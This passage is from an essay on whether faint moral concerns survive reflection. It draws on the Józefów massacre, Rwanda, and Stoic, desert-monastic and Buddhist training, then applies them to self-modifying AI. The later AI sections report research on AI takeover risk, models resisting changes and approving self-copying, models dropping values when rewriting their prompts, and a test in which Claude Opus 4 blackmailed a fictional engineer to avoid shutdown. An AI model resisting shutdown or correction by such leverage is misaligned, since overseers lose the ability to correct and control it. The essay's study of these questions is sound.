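On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered them outside the Polish village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told them they had to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. He said it might help to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and when Trapp protected him from an angry captain, ten or twelve others followed. A lieutenant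 had refused the night before.

More men dropped out as the day went on. Some asked for guard duty, and some lingered by the trucks looking busy. One shot an old woman and couldn't continue. Another learned that his victims were a mother and daughter from the German city of Kassel, and asked to stop. A third missed his target, ran into the forest and vomited. But most kept shooting until evening, with vodka to help them, and killed about 1,500 people. They ate almost nothing that night and drank heavily.

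Browning's *Ordinary Men* (2024), an excerpt from a book first published in 1992, estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Those who had shot all day at Józefów found the later killings easier.

Many of those who got out of shooting did so by saying they were weak. One told his lieutenant that he was "very weak" and couldn't shoot. Like Huck, he may have seen his own compassion only as weakness, or he may have known that his officers would accept weakness more readily than criticism.

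### Why they did it

Perpetrators may believe that killing serves a higher end. The philosopher Jonathan Glover argued in *Humanity* (1999) that people normally hold back from atrocity because they feel sympathy and respect for others and don't want to be the sort of person who commits one. A political faith can weaken both restraints. The historian Claudia Koonz argued in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that the Nazis taught their own ethic, which demanded self-sacrifice for fellow Germans and excluded everyone else. Kopelev's memoir closely fits Glover's account, while Koonz's fits the case of Oskar Groening, an SS man at Auschwitz. *Himmler's Posen speech* reports that Groening explained the murder of Jewish children by saying that the enemy was "the blood in them".

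Ideological belief explains the policemen's killing less well. They attended regular lessons in Nazi ideology, but Browning found the surviving materials dull and mostly about other subjects. Two important pamphlets on race ended by urging readers to have more children. The men were bitter about the massacre at Józefów afterwards and took no pride in it.

At their trials, perpetrators usually said they had to obey orders. But in more than four decades of trials, no defendant documented a case of someone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The lieutenant who refused at Józefów went home to Hamburg and was promoted, while a man who had kept out of the shooting got extra guard duty and no promotion.

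People may also obey when nobody threatens them. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, a scientist told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. About two thirds continued to the end when they could only hear the victim, 40% when they could also see him, and 30% when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. But when other apparent volunteers refused, 90% refused too. Browning thinks conformity mattered more than obedience at Józefów, because Trapp was a weak authority who practically invited his men to leave. One policeman admitted he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward.

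Self-interest also played a part. The lieutenant and another man who refused both explained that they had businesses at home and didn't need a police career. One captain had stomach cramps, which the killings had probably helped to cause, but he hid them from his superiors to keep his command.

The historian Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and argued in 1996 that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought it right to kill them. Some did volunteer for firing squads, and one lieutenant took pleasure in the killing. The policemen said almost nothing about antisemitism to their interrogators, but they had good reason not to mention it, because German law counted racial hatred among the base motives that make a killing murder. Hatred may explain more of what they did than they admitted, but it explains much less of what Kopelev did, since he pitied the people he was helping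 to rob.

The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement can be combined with any of these motives. It holds that people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to what they are doing. They use euphemisms, blame the victims, point to worse crimes by others, pass responsibility to their superiors or think of the victims as less than human. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, students gave stronger shocks to a group after overhearing someone call its members animals. Kravchenko's jargon and Trapp's remark about the bombs fit the theory well. It is harder to establish whether such thoughts enable people to kill or only comfort them afterwards. Browning concludes that the policemen's brutalisation resulted from their first killings rather than causing them.

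These explanations imply different things about compassion. Kopelev was following a moral argument when he suppressed his pity, whereas a policeman who shot because he was afraid of looking soft never had to decide that his pity was mistaken.

### Killing some people and saving others

In 1994, extremists who controlled the Rwandan government organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsi. Many of the killers were Hutu civilians who lived near their victims. The sociologist Aliza Luft showed that the same person might kill on one occasion, hold back on another and save someone on a third. She explains these changes by their ties to a particular victim, whether they could pay to stay out of an attack, pressure from the people around them, and how used to killing they had become. The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii described men who killed in groups but, when alone, helped Tutsi they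 knew.

Hiding a Tutsi was dangerous, so a man who hid a friend evidently gave that friend's life considerable weight, though his attachment didn't extend to strangers. These men resemble the Germans whom Himmler mocked for wanting to spare a particular Jew, but some of the Rwandans did protect the person they wanted to spare.

A man may also have joined the attacks so that nobody would suspect him of hiding a Tutsi wife or neighbour, in which case he killed strangers partly because of his attachment to the person he was hiding. Hutu who refused to take part faced fines, beatings and sometimes death, so fear explains participation better in Rwanda than in Trapp's battalion. Former killers also have an obvious reason to remember the people they saved.

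### How much of this was reflection

Very little of this behaviour came after anyone had deliberately examined their values. The policemen at Józefów had only moments to answer Trapp, in front of their comrades. Browning reports that one of them gave no thought at the time to whether he was doing wrong, and first considered it years later. Kopelev argued with himself, but to calm himself rather than to find out whether he was right. Himmler had thought about his principles for years, but there is no sign that he ever counted his men's distress as evidence against those principles.

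Bennett recommends using sympathy to test principles. Huck never does this. After lying to protect Jim, he reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned him in, and decides to give up on right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. The poet Wilfred Owen did better. He went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there made him almost a pacifist. But Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents should not have let them turn him into a pacifist.

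The people who most need this advice will find it hardest to follow, because nobody can recognise his current principles as bad. Kopelev changed his mind only after he had left the village. In 1945, as a Soviet officer in Germany and still a communist, he protested against Red Army violence towards German civilians. The authorities arrested him, accused him of compassion for the enemy, and sent him to the camps for years. His pity had survived the famine, as Kruglanski's theory of suppressed concerns would predict, and this time he acted on it. He is a rare case, however, and former activists who never reconsidered had less reason to write memoirs like his.

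### Whether the compassion was still there

Some killers seem to have lost their compassion. Men from Trapp's battalion went on to hunt down Jews hiding in the forests, and some volunteered. Decades later, they spoke with little emotion about forcing people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, and said they had only been in the cordon.

Other evidence suggests that the feeling persisted and that people had to manage it. Officers handed out vodka, which they would have had less reason to do if the men had felt nothing. A policeman who didn't drink said that most of the others drank so much because such a life was intolerable sober. On the larger operations, the battalion left most of the brutal work to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, and the deportations moved the killing out of sight.

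But the men may have been reacting less to the victims' deaths than to the experience of killing them. At Józefów they shot people at point-blank range, and blood and brains soaked their uniforms. If pity had been the main cause of their distress, sending people to their deaths by train should have distressed them almost as much. Many of the policemen may have kept mainly an aversion to killing with their own hands, like the one that makes people object to pushing a man off a footbridge.

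The policemen's behaviour when nobody was watching is better evidence of compassion. Browning notes that the testimonies are full of stories of men who disobeyed orders during the roundups and didn't shoot infants or people in hiding. Former policemen had a strong motive to tell such stories, but the stories are consistent with Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave weaker shocks than instructed when the scientist wasn't watching them directly. Compassion probably still influenced many of the policemen at first, but much less as they went on killing.

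Compassion did very little for the victims in either case. Trapp spent the day at Józefów weeping and complaining about his orders, and he used what freedom he had to spare his own men by offering to excuse them from the shooting. Those who accepted handed in their rifles, others did the shooting, and the battalion killed everyone it had orders to kill.

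## Ascetic and contemplative training to remove desires

Philosophers and monks have deliberately tried to get rid of motives, sometimes for a whole lifetime, whereas the policemen of Battalion 101 lost much of their compassion without meaning to. Their training is the closest human case to editing one's own motives, and some of them left detailed instructions. The Stoics, the Christian monks of the Egyptian desert and the Buddhists each had a theory of what a desire is, and designed their training to fit it.

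### A Stoic in a storm

Stoicism began in Athens around 300 BC. Its founders taught that a passion such as fear or grief is a false judgment. Someone terrified of drowning judges that death would be a great evil, but the Stoics held that only vice is truly bad. She could end her terror by correcting that judgment. The Stoics called this goal *apatheia*, freedom from passion. A wise person would still feel joy and take sensible care, because neither depends on a false judgment.

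In *Noctes Atticae*, the Roman writer Aulus Gellius describes crossing the Ionian Sea with an eminent Stoic when a storm nearly sank their ship (Gellius, 1927). The Stoic didn't wail like the other passengers, but he turned ghastly pale. When the sea was calm again, Gellius asked him why, and the philosopher took from his bag a book by the Stoic teacher Epictetus.

Epictetus distinguished how things first strike us from how we then judge them. He said that a sudden crash or news of danger makes even a wise man shrink and turn pale before he can think. Assenting to the thought that something terrible is happening is voluntary, and a fool assents while a wise man refuses. Historians call the involuntary reaction a "first movement".

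The Stoics arguably achieved freedom from fear partly by changing what counts as fear. But refusing assent makes a practical difference, since someone who refuses it has no reason to panic once the first shock has passed. This defence fits the philosopher on the ship less well. Epictetus describes a brief and slight reaction, but this man was still pale after a whole night of storm, perhaps because each new whirlwind renewed the reaction.

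### Evagrius and the eight thoughts

Evagrius of Pontus (c. 345–399) was a deacon who fled Constantinople after an affair with a married woman and spent his last sixteen years in the desert. His *Praktikos* (in Kalvesmaki's *Guide to Evagrius Ponticus*) lists eight kinds of thought that tempt a monk: gluttony, sexual immorality, love of money, sadness, anger, acedia, vainglory and pride. Acedia is a restless boredom that makes a monk hate his cell and keep checking how far the sun has moved. Later writers turned the list into the seven deadly sins.

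Evagrius didn't think having these thoughts was a sin. A monk can't control whether they disturb him, but he can control whether they linger and stir up passions. He sins when he consents to the pleasure of the thought. In *From First Movements to the Seven Cardinal Sins* (Gifford Archives), the historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji argues that the eight thoughts are first movements under another name, though Evagrius attributes many of them to demons.

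Evagrius used other methods besides correcting judgments. Like Plato, he divided the soul into reason, desire and a spirited part that gets angry. He prescribed hunger, hard work and solitude to cool desire, and psalms, patience and mercy to calm anger. He also told monks to observe which thoughts followed which, and to set them against each other. For example, vainglory makes a monk expect honour and lust makes him expect disgrace, so he can use one to drive out the other. Evagrius thought that a monk who could do this was close to apatheia, and that one who could drive out vainglory with humility instead had reached it.

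Evagrius set strict tests for apatheia. A monk has to stay calm in his dreams and when he remembers the things he gave up, and he no longer practises self-control because he has nothing left to control. Someone who resists a desire every day, even successfully, would therefore fail. He also thought that the demons behind passions of the soul, such as anger, keep attacking a monk until he dies.

He didn't want to remove every motive. He thought anger was natural as long as monks directed it at demons and not at people, so he reinterpreted anger by giving it a new object.

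### Buddhist training and the roots of desire

Buddhists trace suffering to craving, including craving for pleasure and for continued existence. They have paid particular attention to desires that a person isn't feeling at the moment. In *The Longer Exhortation to Māluṅkya*, an early discourse, a monk recites five "fetters", among them belief in a self, sensual desire and ill will. The Buddha objects that a baby has no idea of a self or of other beings, yet already has latent tendencies to believe in a self and to hate others. According to a traditional commentary on the *Majjhima Nikāya*, the monk wrongly thought that defilements fetter people only while the defilements are active.

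The monk Buddhaghosa systematised the training in fifth-century Sri Lanka. His manual, the *Visuddhimagga*, distinguishes three ways of abandoning a defilement. Concentration suppresses it, as a pot placed on a pond pushes down the weeds. A person can also replace it with its opposite. Only the third way, cutting it off, is permanent.

Wisdom Library's *Visuddhimagga* sets out a puzzle about when someone using the last method abandons greed. His past greed has gone, and his future greed doesn't exist yet. If he abandons greed while he is greedy, then the insight that removes greed would have to exist alongside it. The manual responds by comparing the training to cutting the root of a young tree that hasn't yet borne fruit. The fruit will never appear, although there was none to destroy. The training likewise removes what would have produced the desire.

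Buddhaghosa's manual describes four stages of this removal. The first removes doubt and belief in a self. The second removes the coarser forms of the remaining sensual desire and resentment, and the third removes the subtler forms. Conceit and the desire to exist last until the fourth. So a person loses the mistaken belief long before she loses the motives connected with it, whereas on the Stoic theory correcting the judgment should be enough to remove the motives.

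### Giving up a desire and no longer having it

In the early discourse *About Khemaka*, the sick monk Khemaka says that he regards no part of his body or mind as a self. The elders conclude that he must be fully liberated. He denies it, because he still has the feeling "I am", although he doesn't identify it with anything in particular. He compares himself to a freshly washed cloth that still smells of lye.

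Someone may also stop feeling a desire without being rid of it. In commentaries translated in *Stories of Old* (Nyanaponika, Ñāṇamoli and Soma, 1963), the elder Mahā-Nāga has believed for sixty years that he is liberated. A former pupil asks him to conjure up an elephant and make it charge at him. Mahā-Nāga jumps up to run away, and the pupil asks whether a liberated person can be timid. Another elder, whose meditation has also suppressed his desires for sixty years, conjures up a girl in a lotus flower and feels lust again as soon as he dwells on her beauty.

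The table compares the people in these stories.

| Person | Endorses the feeling | Has it now | Would have it if provoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrified passenger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pale Stoic, on Epictetus's account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mahā-Nāga before the elephant | No | No | Yes |
| A liberated person, according to Buddhist doctrine | No | No | No |

Like the pale Stoic, Smart expected to feel a reaction he rejected, which in his case was reluctance to break the island promise. An intuition that someone has sincerely disowned and no longer notices could still influence what she does when something provokes it. Asking her would not reveal this, because she could answer sincerely and be mistaken, as Mahā-Nāga was.

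### Compassion and attachment to family

All three traditions tried to keep concern for other people while removing the distress and longing that usually come with it.

Stoics classed pity as a kind of distress, so they tried to eliminate it, but they kept the duty to help. Seneca, a Roman Stoic, wrote in *On Mercy* that a wise man will relieve other people's tears without adding his own. Stoics also stayed with their families. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)*, Epictetus urged his students to marry and have children, though he did neither himself. He advised parents to remind themselves, when kissing a child, that the child is mortal, so that they could bear the child's death.

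Evagrius was much more suspicious of family ties. He wrote that thoughts of home and parents first please a monk, then sadden him because he can't go back. If a monk dreamed of running to join a family feast, Evagrius took it as a sign that his desires were still sick. He admired a monk who, on hearing that his father had died, told the messenger to stop blaspheming because his father, by which he now meant God, was immortal.

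Love was nevertheless one of the goals of the training. Evagrius called it the offspring of apatheia, and described how an experienced monk cured another's troubling fantasies by having him fast and nurse the sick. He doubted that a monk could love all his brothers equally, but thought the monk could meet them all without resentment. He also thought that even charity could lead a monk into temptation. Sorabji retells Evagrius's account of a monk who dreams of raising money for the poor from wealthy ladies, then of the crowds who will praise him, and finally of the church post he will get when its present holder dies.

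Buddhist meditators cultivate the four divine abidings, which are loving-kindness, compassion, gladness and equanimity. The *Visuddhimagga*'s section on them warns that the first two have "near enemies", states easily confused with them. Greed resembles loving-kindness because both involve seeing what is good in a person, and the grief of household life resembles compassion because both involve seeing what has gone wrong. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Perfection of Loving-Kindness* accordingly treats affection that comes from sharing a home as a form of greed. Someone with true loving-kindness is happy to hear that people far away are prospering and doesn't need to be with them.

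In *Udāna 8.8 Visākhāsutta*, a grieving woman tells the Buddha that she would like as many children and grandchildren as there are people in her city. He asks how many people die there each day, and she sees that she would never stop mourning. He says that those with a hundred dear ones have a hundred sufferings. The closing verses, in Sujato's translation, advise having no loved ones at all.

A mother might reply that wishing her son well from any distance, and not minding if she never saw him again, isn't what she means by loving him. Her love would have survived only in a reinterpreted form. Compassion survived better because each tradition had an independent reason to value helping people, even when the feeling itself had to change.

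Minor attachments had no such support. A utilitarian can ignore a man's fondness for an old tree as long as it does no harm, but Evagrius thought that a monk couldn't escape gloom while he was attached to anything on earth. People who set out to remove attachment itself will therefore try to remove even faint, harmless attachments.

### Monks who deny the self and fear its destruction

Derek Parfit thought that people who stopped believing in a lasting self should fear death less and care more about others, and Buddhists make a similar claim. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this by comparing Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer some of the study's questions as a good Buddhist should.

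The monastics firmly rejected the idea of a lasting self. When asked to rate from 0 to 100 how similar their personality and values would be in five years, they all answered zero. And 95% said they reassured themselves about death by reflecting that no self lasts.

The researchers then measured fear of death in 1,585 people, including 300 monastics. Four of the questions were about fear of the self being destroyed. In another task, 1,181 people, including 240 monastics, imagined that they had six months to live and owned the only dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could instead give it to a stranger with the same disease, who would gain between one month and more than five years of life, depending on the case. The table shows the average scores, where higher numbers mean stronger belief or fear, and the share of people who would keep the medicine in every case.

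| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| American Christians | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 | Not asked |

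The monastics said they had no self, but they were more afraid of losing it than any other group. They differed only in this fear, and their overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups. Tibetan culture doesn't explain the result, because lay Tibetans scored lowest of the groups that answered for themselves.

Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics have given up the doctrine of a self but not the sense of one, which people get from remembering their past and imagining their future. They mention the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who writes of his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones. Unlike Christians and Hindus, the monastics don't expect a soul to survive death, so death may threaten the only self they feel they have. But many nonreligious Americans don't expect to survive death either, and they were much less afraid of it.

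The study doesn't show that the training made anyone more fearful or selfish, because nobody measured these people before they entered the monastery. Monastics who have learned to look for selfish attachment in themselves may also be more willing to admit it. The medicine was imaginary, and some monastics may have thought they would do more good with six months than a random stranger would with five years. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with the hope that rejecting the self makes people generous.

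### Meditation and kindness

Experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to meditate. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) combined the results of such trials in healthy adults and found that meditation made people moderately more prosocial overall. It increased compassion and empathy, but had no effect on aggression, prejudice or how connected people felt to others. Compassion increased only in studies where the meditation teacher was also an author, and only when meditators were compared with people on a waiting list rather than people who did another activity. The teacher's enthusiasm or the participants' expectations may therefore explain much of the effect.

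A more recent review, *Spreading positive change*, is more optimistic. It cites a study in which up to nine months of training, including compassion exercises, made people behave more altruistically. But it also cites experiments in which beginners became more helpful after a single session of a few minutes. That is too little time to remove a motive, so these experiments probably show that meditation can temporarily strengthen a kindness people already have.

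### Whether adepts are different

Defenders of these traditions can object that ordinary monastics and volunteers aren't the people the doctrines describe. None of the Tibetan monastics in the study was a long-term meditator. Tibetan philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate grasping at the self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. Khemaka's story illustrates the same distinction. The Tibetan results therefore count against Parfit's hope that a change of belief would be enough, but not against the claim that decades of meditation can do more.

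But the objection would make the doctrine untestable if every failure were taken as proof that the person wasn't really an adept. Mahā-Nāga's pupil reasons this way when he sees his teacher run from the elephant. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing people for their years of practice before seeing how they respond.

In 2012 the psychologists Robert Levenson and Paul Ekman and the monk Matthieu Ricard reported an experiment on a single monk who had meditated for about forty years. He reacted less to a very loud burst of noise when he was meditating than when he was doing a distracting task. But when the noise came without warning, most of his reactions were like those of twelve other men his age. A startle is much simpler than grief or a fear of death, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training can remove an attachment. The result does fit Epictetus's claim that even a wise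 man flinches at a sudden crash.

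## What the human record implies about a reflecting AI

A future AI might be able to rewrite its own motives directly, whereas monks could work on theirs only indirectly, by fasting, nursing the sick or meditating for decades. Nobody has watched an advanced mind rewrite its motives, so researchers who ask whether an AI would keep a slight concern for humans have argued from what humans do, and they disagree about what human behavior implies.

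### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made the hopeful argument in an online exchange with Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka. He defined "kindness" as caring at least a little whether existing weak beings get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak creatures. People kill cows, but he thought they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit.

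Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to Christiano about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. He found this surprising, because humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed and they are at least a million times kinder than that. Humans also have many varied preferences, and a mind with more independent preferences is more likely to have a kind one. Evolution or training would also put very little pressure on a mind to lose a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy.

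The argument from variety depends on how rare kindness is among possible preferences. Suppose a mind has a thousand independent preferences. If each has one chance in a thousand of being kind, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. If each has one chance in a million, the chance is 0.1%. Humans are a single example, so we can't tell from them which of these odds is closer to the truth.

Christiano found one counterargument compelling. Humans became kind before they became clever, and evolution had little time to undo that, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so training could remove its kindness. But he thought this would happen only if being kind lowered the AI's scores. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because an AI that cared slightly about people might kill them in a conflict anyway.

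### How a slight concern could fail people

Soares agreed that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in exactly the right way, would give living humans a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings who understood friendship. The fish would then get what he wanted for them instead of what they wanted. On this view, an agent can spend nothing on a concern it has never rejected, because it prefers a close substitute.

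In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky add that preferences distort each other. People who love nature would probably remove parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them too. There are also many ways to interpret "free people getting what they want". An AI could grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger. In a footnote, they say they wouldn't expect such a concern to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself, but they give no separate argument for this.

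Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else. He thought some utilitarians might "help" people in a way that most people would consider as bad as murder, but that this was unusual. Soares was more worried about creatures with inconsistent preferences, who might agree to every step and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

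Habryka expected that kindness would not survive reflection in humans either. He thought it more likely than not that he would eventually see no reason to favour beings alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. Christiano took him to mean that people would sacrifice existing creatures for impartial benefit, and did not believe that humans would give up 99% of their kindness in this way.

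Habryka was predicting that reflection would reinterpret kindness, though Christiano had understood him to predict that impartial benefit would override it. Habryka clarified his view with the example of a modern person who does nothing for the gods in the sky. She has stopped using the concept of a god to decide what to care about, rather than deciding that other things matter more. He thought that "preferences" and "weak agents" might turn out to be similarly confused concepts.

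One weakness of the comparison with gods is that humans would still exist and could object to what the AI was doing, whereas someone who stops believing in gods concludes that nobody was receiving her offerings. An AI might decide that humans' objections didn't amount to preferences, but it would need a reason. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Habryka that most people would, on reflection, want to preserve those who wanted to go on living. He added that people might also commit to this before they finished reflecting.

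### The hopeful inference, step by step

Suppose that an AI already has a slight concern for humans. To infer from the human case that the concern would save people, one needs roughly these premises:

1. Humans who reflect keep weak concerns for others.
2. They keep them because of reflection itself, and not because of human biology or society.
3. An AI's reflection would be similar.
4. The concern that survives would protect people who are alive.

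If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 24% chance that all four were true. At 30% each, the chance would be 0.8%. Both are too low to justify trusting an AI with humanity's survival. But Christiano was arguing against the view that a slight concern would almost certainly be absent or useless, and even 0.8% is too high to fit some versions of that view.

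The first premise is more plausible for kindness than for most minor intuitions, because kindness towards weak strangers is broad and well connected even when it is faint. The restriction of that kindness to beings who already exist is less secure, because a total utilitarian gives them no priority over beings who could replace them. Habryka expected to lose this restriction, and living people would need it.

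The second premise has less support. In several of the human cases, a concern persisted after the person had concluded against it, but because of something other than reflection, such as habit for Smart or guilt and family ties for Singer. Ross's belief in promises did survive his attempt to reason himself out of it, but his upbringing could explain that. The formal model of reflective equilibrium leaves out the influence of body and family, and it keeps an isolated judgment only for some choices of weights.

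### Where an AI would differ

Whether an AI would reflect like a human depends on several differences, which don't all point the same way.

| Humans | A reflecting AI | Likely effect on a weak concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot delete an unwanted feeling | May be able to alter itself | Protects a concern it endorses and endangers one it doesn't |
| Reflect for a few decades | Could reflect for much longer | Harmful, because the concern has more time to change |
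| Share a biology with the people they help | Shares none | Harmful, because its idea of help may be strange |
| Hear complaints from those they affect | May become too powerful to correct | Harmful |
| Die without leaving exact copies | Others can copy or retrain it | Depends on who does so and why |
| Learn their values from other people | Learns from human writing and training towards stated values | Helpful, if the training works |

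An AI that could edit itself would judge each change by the values it had at the time. If it gave humans a weight of one millionth, it would see losing that concern as a very small loss, but it would still need some benefit to outweigh that loss. The danger is greater if the AI has the concern without endorsing it, as the monk Khemaka had the feeling of "I am", because the AI might simply delete it.

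An AI's willingness to change may also depend on what it takes itself to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used extra training to give language models new descriptions of themselves. Some of the models then more often rejected changes to themselves and approved of copying themselves. A description could have this effect without mentioning any goals. The models were choosing between options in imaginary scenarios, and the paper did not test whether they would act the same way outside them.

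Copying would expose AIs to competition. Some participants in the online discussion expected this to eliminate slight concerns for humans, because AIs that used no resources on humans would outgrow those that did. This would happen very slowly if helping humans reduced an AI's growth only slightly. An AI that grew by a millionth less than its rivals in each generation would take almost 700,000 generations to fall to half their size. An early delay would matter much more. Christiano thought that an AI might lose about a month by not making the Earth uninhabitable. If AI industry doubled every month, the delayed AI would be half as large as its rivals from then on.

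Learning from human writing helps only somewhat, since the writing covers the whole range of human kindness and cruelty. The researcher Steven Byrnes also expects a future kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people. Even if imitation continues, he thinks developers will rely more and more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results.

### Whether language models have values to reflect on

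Today's language models are the only AIs on which anyone can test these ideas, and it is unclear how far they have values of their own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

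P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a formula of this kind predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent. It did so better for larger models. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

Preferences can become more coherent without losing weak concerns, because consistent preferences can give a value any weight. But the method would have trouble detecting a weak concern. If the means of two outcomes differ by a tenth of the noise in the answers (the square root in the formula), the model picks the better outcome 54% of the time, and telling this from indifference takes about 600 answers. A concern a millionth as strong as the noise would be undetectable.

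Other researchers doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. For *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The largest of three GPT-5.4 models passed this test in 41% of comparisons when it answered immediately and 59% when it reasoned first. The middle model passed in 54% and 74%, and the smallest in 25% and 58%. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size, but a little reasoning raised it in all three models. Ajayi and colleagues did not examine whether weak preferences disappeared in the process.

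A model's coherent choices may also have little influence on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that urging models to do well changed the quality of their work. It also tested offering them outcomes they had ranked highly, and concluded that coherent choices are not evidence that such outcomes motivate a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it. If so, a model might show concern for humans in one setting but not in another, even without reflecting.

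### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A few experiments let models revise their own values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before every conversation). Each model could write a new version, test it in trial conversations, and either adopt it or declare itself finished. Stroganov gave the model no goal in some of the 54 runs and told it to make itself better or happier in others.

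Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version. No model wrote values that favoured deception or seizing power. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped the wording for at least one of four basic values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty). Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt from 269 words to eight that no longer explicitly mentioned helpfulness: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

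On average, the models mentioned the user in 99% of the prompts they wrote to improve themselves and 31% of those they wrote to be happier. Stroganov had told them that this meant their own happiness, not the user's, which probably explains much of the difference. But the difference also suggests how a concern can drop out of a model's stated values when the model reflects on a question that doesn't involve that concern.

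These models changed only their instructions, not their training, so dropping a value from the prompt is more like ceasing to profess a belief than losing the feeling behind it. When Stroganov questioned five of the models without any prompt, each gave values closer to those in its own final prompts than to those in any other model's. Rewriting could also have no visible effect on behaviour. GPT-4o revised one prompt 101 times, and a blind judge who made 20 comparisons of answers from before and after a revision never reliably preferred either one.

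Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave a coding agent short statements of values while it improved a program over many sessions. Agents told to value openness to change generally scored better than those told to value conservation. On one task, Liang and colleagues also let the agents revise their values in every session. The gap in scores between agents with different values shrank to about a third of its original size, as the highest scores fell and the lowest rose. Most of the statements became specific to the task and several times longer.

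These agents seem to have reinterpreted general values as advice about their current task, much as Smart reinterpreted moral rules as aids to doing good. Sonnet cut its values down, whereas these agents elaborated theirs, so the results don't show a tendency common to all models. Neither study gave a model a slight concern for someone and checked whether the model kept it.

### Coherence learned from human writing

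Researchers can also train a model to make its answers fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study ways to make models more accurate without showing them correct answers, and connect this work to reflective equilibrium. They call a set of answers coherent if the original model gives the whole set a high probability. Their algorithm picks a question, draws a new answer given the current answers to all the other questions, and repeats.

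Coherence of this kind might preserve minor intuitions better than a demand for simple principles does. Suppose 70% of the people who would give the island fortune to the hospital also write that the promise counts for something. A model that has learned this pattern gives "hospital, and the promise counts" a higher probability than "hospital, and the promise counts for nothing". It would tend to keep the intuition even if no principle explained it. It would be less likely to keep an intuition that hardly anyone shares. Qiu and colleagues focused on accuracy and did not test this on moral concerns.

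Developers also train models towards values they have written down. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares reflective equilibrium with training in which a model criticises and improves its answers by the principles in a "constitution". Brophy points out that this training revises the answers to fit the principles but not the reverse, although the model may reinterpret the principles. Training therefore can't delete a concern for humans from the constitution or add an intuition that its writers left out. Such training can also fail under pressure. Brophy mentions a test in May 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

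### What a weight of one millionth buys

Even if a concern for humans keeps its weight, the AI may not spend anything on it. Let *w* be the weight of humans and *x* the share of resources they get, with everything else going to the AI's other goals. The AI chooses *x* to maximise

V = *w* f(*x*) + (1 − *w*) f(1 − *x*)

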